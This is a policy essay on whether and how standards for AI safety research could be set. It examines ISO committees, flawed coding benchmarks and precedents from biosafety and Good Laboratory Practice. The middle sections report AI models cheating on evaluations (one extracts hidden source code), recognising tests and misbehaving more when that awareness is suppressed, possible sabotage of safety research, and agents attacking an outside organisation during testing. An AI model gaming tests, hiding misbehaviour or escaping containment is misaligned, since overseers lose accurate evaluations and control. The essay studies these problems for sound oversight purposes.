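In 2019 Cihon found the leading AI laboratories "conspicuously absent" from this work. He noted that OpenAI's charter treated research on standards as something to share in the future. Six years later, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were still largely absent. These companies had no tradition of taking part and little reason to start, because AI systems, unlike the internet, don't need a common standard to function. They preferred quicker bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

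Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as an example of a company starting to use ISO 42001. Cihon had recommended that the Partnership on AI consider a formal liaison with the standards committees, and ISO now lists the Partnership as a liaison organisation of SC 42, along with MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks. A liaison organisation can read the committee's documents and contribute to its work but cannot vote. Laboratories can therefore contribute indirectly through these organisations. Their role is hard to describe more exactly because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, there is very little public data on who proposes standards or helps draft them.

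### Do large companies control the process?

While some laboratories stay away, other technology companies may have too much influence. One interviewee said that Big Tech pays experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but the imbalance is plausible. Interviewees also said that a multinational company can place its experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so a company with staff in ten countries can try to influence ten votes.

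Quicker procedures could make this worse. A publicly available specification is already written when it is submitted, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts receive less rigorous scrutiny and risk corporate capture. Openness is also a concern in the EU, where the complainant in a European Ombudsman case had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21.

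Defenders can reply that a company cannot win an argument at ISO just by stating its interests. Cihon thinks even a single researcher can have considerable influence because the debate is technical. This is a safeguard against plainly bad rules, but it works less well when several rules are technically sound and one of them suits a particular company, as Cihon acknowledges.

Another reply is to bring in more people. SC 42's liaison organisations include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have invited a wider range of people to comment on early drafts, though some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that they would not have meaningful influence without full participation. Wider participation also slowed the work, because newcomers who could attend only some of the meetings reopened questions that the committee had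 almost settled.

This problem would be particularly awkward for a standard on research conduct, because the people who know most about dangerous training runs work for the companies that would have to pay for the precautions. Without them, the standard may be poorly informed, but if they dominate the drafting, it may require little more than their companies already do. Roberts and Ziosi report support for small, continuing grants to academics and participants from the Global South. Grants to independent safety researchers would be a cheap way to bring in some expertise that doesn't depend on a developer.

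### Leaving the newest problems to others

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards organisations should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which are well established, and write fairly general rules for processes and management. These organisations should leave "leading-edge" technical work, such as detailed methods for testing the newest models, to quicker bodies.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was to let new organisations replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet protocols are network standards, whereas AI safety standards are mostly enforced standards, which companies have less reason to write by themselves. The traditional bodies have certification systems and influence with governments, which may help give companies that reason. The other alternative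 was for ISO to make more use of its fast procedures. Roberts and Ziosi thought this would weaken the consensus that gives ISO's standards their authority and still leave it slower than its new competitors.

The study's main case was bias in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that it represents all of AI governance. Some of the difficulties are specific to fairness. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. Countries are less likely to disagree about whether a rotated picture still shows a car, but they could well disagree about how much risk a laboratory may take. A standard for research conduct would therefore probably face more disagreement between countries than one for robustness tests.

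The distinction between trailing and leading edge is still useful for safety research, because a conduct standard contains some of each. Testing whether a new model can break out of an isolated computer is a leading-edge problem. Much of the rest is ordinary management. A laboratory could be required to classify each planned experiment by risk, name the person who approves it, keep a log that the AI system can't alter, and decide in advance who may stop the run. SC 42 has already written a management standard and is finishing one on logging, so these requirements would be fairly familiar to it. It has also begun a project on what data AI incident reports should contain, which could be extended to accidents during testing.

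The general standard could then refer to a separate document for the tests. Under ISO and IEC rules, when a standard cites another document with a date, only that edition applies, and when it cites one without a date, the latest edition applies. TS 8200 cites documents both ways. A conduct standard could in principle cite a test method without a date, and laboratories would then have to use each new version of the method as soon as it came out, without waiting years for the conduct standard to be redrafted. National members might object that they were approving requirements they had not yet seen.

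Such an arrangement needs an outside body that can write good tests and keep them current. Roberts and Ziosi thought government AI safety institutes were well suited to this work, but found that the institutes' links with the standards organisations appeared weak. ISO's list of SC 42's liaison organisations includes neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any of these institutes.

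## Is the gap a market failure, or is the science too young to standardise?

No institute can write a good test of human oversight until somebody knows what the test should measure. Standards for safety research may therefore be missing mainly because the science is too young, and only partly because companies lack a reason to write them.

In one kind of experiment, researchers plant faults in a long program and count how many the reviewers find. A result of 80 per cent covers only the faults the researchers thought to plant. A capable AI system that was hiding a fault might choose a subtler one, and researchers cannot count faults that no one has found. A standard could make every laboratory run this experiment the same way without anyone knowing whether it measures the right thing.

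Roberts and Ziosi describe a similar difficulty with bias. Researchers have thoroughly studied how to reduce bias in systems that sort people or things into groups, but they agree much less about how to reduce it in language models, which write text for many purposes. A standards committee needs consensus to publish anything. Agreement on how to measure oversight is probably even further away, because researchers have recently had trouble measuring much simpler things.

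### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Coding ability should be easier to measure than oversight, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Yet in 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in two widely used coding benchmarks. Both give a model a description of a problem in real software, then run hidden tests on its changes to the code.

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a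 function, so a program that worked perfectly could still fail.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best score was already 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark could measure little further progress. The models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce solutions or the exact wording of some problems.

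OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70 per cent were sound, the leading pass rate of 80.3 per cent must have included some broken tasks.

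### One set of runs, three results

METR (2026) had a different problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

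| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to last 16 hours or more, so the suite provides little evidence about very long tasks.

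A standard could settle how to score cheating, which would make different laboratories' figures easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate.

### Models that recognise a test

The most serious measurement problem for oversight research is that a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5.

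Even this measurement is unsettled, because Li and colleagues found that the ranking of models could change depending on which AI system had written the replies in the real conversations. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell tests from real use by reading models' internal activity. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, a lower rate than two earlier models. But when AISI showed it a test and a real conversation side by side, it picked out the test 80 per cent of the time, more often than either earlier model.

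This recognition can affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed one of the internal signals connected with testing, Opus 4.6 misbehaved moderately more often in Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic cautions that the model may suspect a test as part of recognising attempts at misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. The effect was much clearer in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studied a model that produced a particular marker in its output. The marker appeared more often when the instructions described the situation as an evaluation, and almost never when they said it was not one.

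### The harm of standardising too early

All this supports waiting, partly because a bad standard is hard to withdraw. OpenAI could drop its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro by publishing a web page, but an ISO committee would have to reopen the text and seek consensus again. Contracts and laws that cite the old edition might keep it in use even longer.

A standard with a pass mark also encourages developers to focus on passing. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A standard that capped the rate of visible misbehaviour would reward a developer equally for a well-behaved model and for one that hides its misbehaviour well.

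An early standard could give false assurance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6. But the model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence either way. The model could have passed an early standard that required only that tests find no such misbehaviour.

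### The harm of waiting

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Waiting to standardise has already made results hard to compare. In the summary Anthropic published, AISI reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.4 per cent of interactions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives 26.5 per cent for the same model, or 36.3 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The difference may come from the choice of scenarios or the method of counting, but a reader of the summary can't tell. These figures all come from one institute, and results from competing companies are likely to be even harder to reconcile.

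Researchers also repeat mistakes. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had tests that rejected correct programs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to fix this, found the same fault there in 2026, and then found it again in SWE-Bench Pro. With a short written procedure for checking new benchmarks, researchers might have caught some of these faults earlier.

Waiting to set standards does not prevent lock-in either. OpenAI writes that SWE-bench Verified became a "standard metric" in announcements of new models, although no standards organisation had approved it. Companies will compare their models somehow, and if nobody chooses a test deliberately, they may settle on the most convenient one.

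### Four cases

The two explanations make different predictions. If the obstacle is distance from a sale, standards should appear close to a sale even when the science is poor, and fail to appear far from one even when the science is good. If the obstacle is immature science, standards should appear wherever the science is good, regardless of distance from a sale. Four practices cover the possible combinations of good or poor science and closeness to a sale.

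| Practice | State of the science | Distance from a sale | Transaction distance predicts | Maturity predicts | First standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness tests for image classifiers | Fairly mature | Short | A standard | A standard | ISO/IEC report in 2021, full standard in 2023 |
| Safety benchmarks for chatbots | Immature | Short | A standard | No standard | Consortium benchmark in 2024 |
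| Containing an AI system under test | Mostly mature | Long | No standard | A standard | None from the main AI committees by June 2026 |
| Overseeing systems more capable than people | Immature | Long | No standard | No standard | None from the main AI committees by June 2026 |

Image classifiers and the oversight of very capable systems can't separate the explanations, because both predict the same result. Chatbot benchmarks and containment can.

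MLCommons released a trial version of its chatbot safety benchmark in April 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, and a full version called AILuminate that December. The science was not settled, but millions of people were already using chatbots, and MLCommons was able to write a benchmark for them anyway. By contrast, ISO and IEC published their first report on the robustness of neural networks about eight years after researchers described adversarial images in 2013. Part of the difference is that a consortium works faster than an international committee.

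Containing an AI system during a test draws on decades of work in computer security. The US Department of Defense, a very large buyer of computer systems, published criteria for judging their security in 1983. Yet the main AI committees had written no rules for containment, even though tests of AI systems had led to break-ins at outside organisations.

Immature science is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gap, because basic precautions such as isolated computers and protected logs require no new science and still have no standard. The science of containment may nevertheless be less mature than it looks, since an AI agent that searches for weaknesses in its enclosure is harder to contain than ordinary software.

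Both informative cases therefore favour transaction distance, but not decisively. The chatbot result depends on counting a consortium's benchmark as a standard. If only formal international standards count, that case favours the maturity explanation instead, because SC 42 had just begun its specification on red teaming in June 2026. There are also only two cases, and the judgments about maturity are open to dispute.

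It seems most plausible that demand largely determines whether a standard appears, while the state of the science determines its quality. SWE-bench Verified fits this well, since developers adopted it widely and it had serious flaws. For the oversight of very capable systems, demand is weak and the science is immature. Fixing only one of these problems would not be enough, since a regulator could require a standard now and still get a poor one.

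Some of the science's immaturity may result from the market failure, because each laboratory would rather let others pay for shared test methods.

### Rules for reporting before rules for method

Researchers could agree on some useful rules, such as definitions, before they agree on the best experiment. "Test awareness" can mean that a model brings up the possibility of a test unasked, or that it can identify a test when someone asks. Opus 4.6 scored low on one and high on the other, so a report that used the phrase without defining it could overstate or understate the model's awareness.

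They could also agree on what records to keep. METR was able to give three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had kept records of the cheating attempts and could score them differently. Without those records, nobody could have found out how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

Medicine has tried such rules on a large scale. In trial registration, researchers publicly record what they will measure before they enrol patients, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for something favourable. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in 2004 that its journals would require registration for publication. Zarin and colleagues (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered trials in May and 22,714 in October, after the rule took effect.

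Researchers who registered a trial did not always follow their plan. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and found that only 147 were adequately registered. Nearly a third of those had discrepancies between their registered and published outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that registration led researchers to report results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, around when registration began, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing a flattering outcome to report, but ordinary treatment had also improved,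 which left new treatments less room to do better.

In 1996 a group of researchers and editors first published CONSORT, a checklist of what reports of randomised trials should include, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and how many patients dropped out. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Of 27 measures of complete reporting, 25 favoured the endorsing journals, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Few of the underlying studies adjusted for other differences between the journals. CONSORT therefore probably improved reporting somewhat, a smaller achievement than improving the trials themselves.

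The CONSORT checklist is an imperfect precedent for oversight research. Medicine's best-known early randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, dates from 1948, so doctors had used the method for almost fifty years before CONSORT standardised how to report it. Oversight researchers have no equivalent method to build a checklist around. Registration is a closer model, because researchers can write down a plan in advance whatever the experiment's design.

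### What a report of an oversight experiment would contain

Souly and colleagues asked four models to help with safety research in simulated work at an AI company, and looked for signs that a model was deliberately doing the work badly. They found no confirmed sabotage.

Another AI model played the users and supplied the results of the tested model's actions. It could rewind a conversation and try again, so one scenario might have several versions. Suppose the tested model mentions a test in one of four versions, but not in the last. The rate is zero if only the last version counts, 100 per cent if a mention in any version counts, and 25 per cent if all versions are averaged. Souly and colleagues defined these measures separately, and a reporting standard could require the same without deciding which is best.

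Applied to the experiment with planted faults, a reporting standard might ask for the items in this table.

| What researchers would report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The question, main outcome and planned number of runs, registered in advance | Researchers could otherwise pick the most flattering result |
| The exact model version, its tools and any access to its reasoning | AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5 |
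| The reviewers' experience, time limit and AI assistance | Experts with a week may find what novices miss in an afternoon |
| How the researchers chose the faults | Planted faults may be easier to find than deliberately hidden ones |
| The rule for scoring success, failure and cheating, with results under other reasonable rules | METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| Checks on any automatic grader | In AISI's study, every flagged case of sabotage that people reviewed was a false alarm |
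| How often the model mentioned a test, and how well it recognised one when asked | For Opus 4.6 these figures were 2.3 and 80 per cent |
| All discarded runs and the uncertainty in the result | Discarding cheating attempts left METR without data for several informative long tasks |
| Who supplied access and who could block publication | OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR sharing conclusions based on confidential information |

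Li and colleagues already recommend reporting test awareness alongside the results of safety evaluations, and METR voluntarily disclosed OpenAI's right of review. Most of the other items would also take little work compared with running the experiment. Developers might object to publishing details that help attackers or competitors, so a standard would need to let them give some information only to a trusted reviewer.

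Complete reporting can't fix a badly designed experiment, but it would give other researchers a much better chance of noticing the flaws. A laboratory could fill in every row and still have measured how people find easy faults in a program written by a model that had identified the task as a test.

Medical editors could enforce their rules because researchers wanted to publish in their journals. Much of the evidence about frontier models appears in documents that the developers publish themselves, without an editor's approval. Someone else with power over the developers, such as an insurer or a government, would have to require the checklist.

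## How did public bodies come to set standards for research in other fields?

Governments have occasionally made laboratories follow written rules for research. Cihon wrote in 2019 that standards for fundamental research approaches were "without precedent". He knew that safety standards for biological laboratories had spread around the world but thought they did not apply directly to cutting-edge research.

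Genetic engineering is a fairly clear example of a public body setting standards for basic research early in a field's development. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued detailed rules for some of the newest experiments in biology, six years before the first genetically engineered medicine went on sale. No international standards organisation wrote these rules. A much-revised version is still in force.

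### A voluntary agreement that needed a funder

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms. They could put this recombinant DNA into bacteria such as *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered bacterium might cause an epidemic or resist antibiotics, and by 1974 they had called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. They agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume.

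Nobody could enforce the agreement. Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 it was losing its influence over scientists. Self-regulation is unlikely ever to have a much better chance than it had here, since the scientists had proposed the precautions themselves and hardly any of them had a product to sell.

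An NIH committee was already turning the Asilomar principles into detailed rules. It had little evidence of how dangerous any particular experiment was, and Fredrickson describes its members as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He insisted on a public hearing, which NIH had no duty to hold, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. The guidelines were stricter than the scientists' own recommendations, according to a notice of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

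The guidelines specified the level of containment required for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from a level-one laboratory, for organisms that scientists considered harmless, to a level-four laboratory with airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using a host organism that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Each institution had a committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, but NIH at first made most decisions itself. American scientists preferred this because they didn't want local committees second-guessing their experiments.

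The guidelines were not law, but scientists followed them, partly out of professional obligation and partly, as the National Library of Medicine notes, for fear of losing NIH funding. Fredrickson also planned to ask journals to have authors describe their containment measures, which would have added some pressure to comply at publication.

### Laboratories without public money

NIH funded most of this research, and other federal agencies readily agreed to apply the guidelines to the work they funded. Applying them to companies was harder. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all such research in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, scientists campaigned against them, and none passed.

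Accounts differ on whether regulators forced private laboratories to follow the guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators compelled the few private laboratories in the field to do so. Fredrickson describes the regulators' powers as narrow and says only that using them had been helpful in exploring an alternative to a law. In 1980 NIH added a procedure for companies to submit their projects voluntarily. It therefore seems safest to treat private compliance as largely voluntary, though under the threat of legislation. Companies also had a reason not to submit projects, because NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets in the documents they sent.

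Publicly funded scientists mostly complied, but not always. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They then repeated the work with a certified one and announced the result without mentioning the breach.

Three decades of this research caused no accidental new epidemic. The guidelines were probably only part of the reason, because the danger was probably smaller than people had feared. About 80 per cent of studies used the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and experts on infection thought this strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson regretted that the committee had not consulted more of these experts before writing the rules.

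The NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA research needed revision within six months, but they contained no procedure for it, and they barely changed until January 1979 while the science advanced. The revised version exempted many harmless experiments, gave researchers' own institutions more responsibility and included a procedure for further changes. NIH relaxed the guidelines twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 its advisory committee voted to exempt research with the K-12 strain of E. coli.

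Recombinant DNA research got a standard in 1976 because its main funder demanded one, even though the science was immature and far from producing anything to sell. This is evidence against the idea that either condition prevents standards. The standard fitted the risks poorly because people knew so little about them. The case supports the view that demand largely determines whether a standard appears and the state of the science determines how good it is. It also suggests that an early standard does less harm if its author can relax it quickly.

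Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, treat the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists did write most of the rules, but their voluntary agreement was already weakening after a year, and the version that lasted was backed by NIH funding.

### Biosafety rules in 2025 and 2026

NIH still uses its funding to enforce its guidelines. Compliance with the current guidelines is a condition of its awards, and they apply to NIH-supported institutions that do this kind of research. A university with NIH support therefore can't avoid them by paying for a risky experiment with a private donation.

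In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines and invited comments until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) states that the policy aims to cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. NIH (2026) lists the main changes. The policy would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. A single member of a biosafety committee could approve some low-risk experiments, which the current rules do not permit. Institutions would have to publish every incident report on their websites, including those too minor to send to NIH.

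Biosafety committees have had to publish their meeting minutes since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. By contrast, INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, kept its reports confidential so that utilities would be candid. If INPO was right, NIH's public reports may leave out some of the accidents that researchers find most embarrassing.

A separate policy for the most dangerous experiments, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that nobody should undertake some life sciences research, at home or abroad, "in any circumstance". Even this policy works mainly by prohibiting federal funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists penalties of up to five years without funding and possible claims under the False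 Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Institutions that take federal money must also monitor some of their research funded by other sources.

The federal policy on gain-of-function research still largely does not cover laboratories that receive no federal money. The executive order behind the policy asked for a legislative proposal to close any gaps in the government's authority, according to the policy tracker PRIA. The funding ban is due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some specialists fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

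### Good Laboratory Practice

A company that pays for its own research may care little about grants but a great deal about permission to sell its products. Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for safety tests on drugs and chemicals, relies on companies wanting that permission.

Public rules for laboratory testing followed a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the 1970s. The laboratory conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 per cent of all tests done in private laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*. Some of its work was fraudulent, and courts later convicted employees of both the laboratory and Monsanto, one of its clients. A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*.

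Customer demand had not prevented any of this, because the laboratory's customers were the companies whose products it tested, and they wanted results that would satisfy a regulator. AI developers that hire their own evaluators may be in a similar position.

The FDA issued its rule on 22 December 1978, and it took effect the following June. A laboratory must write a plan for each study, name a director responsible for it, and have people who are not working on the study monitor it. The laboratory must also keep the original records and specimens. If it reports that 100 rats lived for two years, an inspector can ask to see the weighing records for all 100.

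The rule has force because the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale. A company applying for approval must declare whether its laboratory studies followed the rule and explain any that did not. The FDA can refuse to rely on a study that broke the rule, and can disqualify a laboratory whose failures are serious enough. The company may then have to pay to repeat the study and delay the product.

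In May 1979, before the rule took effect, about 800 people attended three half-day briefings on how to comply and asked some 300 questions, according to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979). They came from 149 laboratories belonging to companies that sponsored studies, 68 contract laboratories, 10 government laboratories and only 19 universities.

Other countries needed reliable tests too, and a company might have to repeat the same animal study for each of them. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted common principles of Good Laboratory Practice. Its members also agreed on the mutual acceptance of data, which means that if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the principles and the OECD's test methods, regulators in the others must accept the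 data for their own assessments. A company can therefore use one study in many countries, which gives it a reason to follow the rules even where inspectors are few. Good Laboratory Practice is an enforced standard, but this agreement gave it some of the benefits of a network standard.

Good Laboratory Practice has not ended fraud. ENSSER, a network of scientists that campaigns on environmental risks and is critical of the system, points to a case of fraud at Craven Laboratories in the 1990s. It also argues that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee the scientific quality of a study. That is plainly right, because a laboratory can keep perfect records of a test that was too short to detect cancer.

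Good Laboratory Practice also does little to contradict Cihon, because it is a standard for research quite close to a sale. The FDA's rule covers studies that support an application for a product and excludes basic exploratory studies.

### A private standard that came later

In November 2019, ISO published ISO 35001 on managing biological risks in laboratories. It is a process standard, broadly similar in design to ISO 14001. A laboratory identifies its risks, decides who is responsible for them and checks whether its precautions work. By then, many laboratories already had biosafety committees, safety officers and decades of practice because of public rules. ISO 35001 has no penalties of its own, so a laboratory has to follow it only if a funder, regulator or partner insists.

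| | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Good Laboratory Practice | ISO 35001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Scientists' warnings, before any known accident | Fraud at a major testing laboratory | Wish for a common way to manage biological risks |
| Author | NIH, with a committee of scientists | FDA, then the OECD | ISO's committee of experts |
| Lever | Research funding, with some pressure from journals | Market approval | None of its own |
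| Laboratories it binds | Those at institutions with NIH support | Those whose studies support a product application | Those whose funder, regulator or partner requires it |
| Evidence | Wide compliance with some breaches; no epidemic, but the risk was probably low | Laboratories prepared quickly; some fraud continued | Little evidence either way |

### Which levers could reach AI research?

AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference in 2017. It produced a set of principles, one of which is that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Cihon reports that about 1,300 AI and robotics researchers had signed the principles. But no funder with NIH's influence turned them into detailed rules and made compliance a condition of funding.

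Grant conditions would now apply to little frontier research, because private companies pay for most of it. They would be more useful for the academics and non-profit groups that study oversight, some of whom already receive public grants. A funder could require them to register their experiments in advance and report the results in a common format. That would help establish standards for research methods, but would not govern the most dangerous training runs.

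Refusing data works only where the product needs approval. A regulator that decides whether a hospital may use an AI diagnostic tool can insist on properly conducted tests of that tool. It has much less reason to ask how the developer tested a different model that never left the company. However, if several governments required safety tests for advanced AI, an agreement to accept each other's results could make a common test method attractive to developers, who would otherwise have to repeat similar tests in each country.

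Government contracts could substitute for grants. Standards clauses like those in US Department of Defense contracts usually concern the work the government is buying, but they could also cover a company's other work. NIH applies its guidelines to an institution's other research as well as the project it funds, and a government could similarly require an AI company to follow a conduct standard in all its training and testing. A company that falsely certified compliance might then face a claim under the False Claims Act.

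The weakness is that a developer can turn the contract down. Few university biology departments could manage without federal grants, but a frontier developer with millions of paying customers might well do without a government contract. A government that badly wants the best available model may also not insist on the standards.

Computing power is harder for developers to do without. Cihon imagined monitoring hardware. A seller of computing power could also ask any customer planning a very large training run to prove that it follows a safety standard. This would reach developers regardless of who funded their research.

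Biologists have been debating a similar control on suppliers. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among 69 people who signed an open letter asking Congress to require such checks, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2026).

But a DNA sequence is a much better guide to likely danger than an order for computing power, because two training runs of the same size could produce models with very different abilities. Some developers also own their data centres, so there may be no independent supplier to refuse them. And a rule for large training runs might not cover what happens after training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and testing a model usually takes much less computing power than training it.

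Cihon also imagines software that won't start training a model until a researcher records the safety risks and precautions. This would be cheap and might make the checklist a habit. But a company that writes its own training software could remove this step, so inspections would still be necessary.

A policy in one large country can affect other countries. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global agreement so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits. AI companies could behave similarly. Cihon also warns that they could pressure governments to weaken their rules by choosing, or seeming likely to choose, countries with lighter ones.

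### Where the comparison with biology fails

Recombinant DNA research and AI development differ most obviously in money, but also in how much is known before the work begins. NIH's committee could assign an experiment to a containment level in advance, though partly by guesswork, because it knew which organisms the DNA came from and which host would receive it. An AI developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. A conduct standard for AI would therefore need further checks during and after training, with authority to stop the work at each stage.

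Containment also works differently for AI than for biology. A weakened bacterium may die outside the laboratory, but a copied AI model works on any suitable computer. An AI agent under test may also study the barriers around it and look for a way through, which microbes don't do. Copying the four levels of biological containment would give AI laboratories a set of categories without showing that any of the barriers held.

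The scientists also had unusual incentives. Prominent biologists, including James Watson and David Baltimore, asked NIH for common rules, partly so that researchers across the country could work to a predictable standard. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on experiments at its universities and set up a committee to inspect them, and Fredrickson feared a patchwork of local restrictions. AI developers might accept a national standard for the same reason, but they compete for customers and investors as well as scientific credit, so a delay hurts them more.

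The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH, which paid for most recombinant DNA research, should not also regulate it. A government that buys AI for its armed forces while setting safety rules for the seller would have a similar conflict of interest. It would also know less about AI than NIH knew about recombinant DNA. NIH ran a leading research centre and could call on university scientists who published their methods, while much of the knowledge about frontier AI belongs to the companies that a standard would restrict. To write such a standard, a government would first need technical staff who could test the companies' claims.

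## What can government technical institutes contribute?

The United States and Britain already employ such staff. The American institute is part of NIST, the national measurement institute. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. The British institute is AISI, where Souly and colleagues ran their sabotage experiment.

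The two institutes can influence standards because they know how to measure AI systems and have no AI product to sell, but they cannot fine a developer or stop it from training a model.

### What companies don't do for each other

An institute can fund methods that benefit everyone, even when they cost more than they are worth to the laboratories. NIST lists research done before standardisation among its regular tasks. One result is a draft guide to designing AI evaluations, which sets out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards work, describes the guide in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

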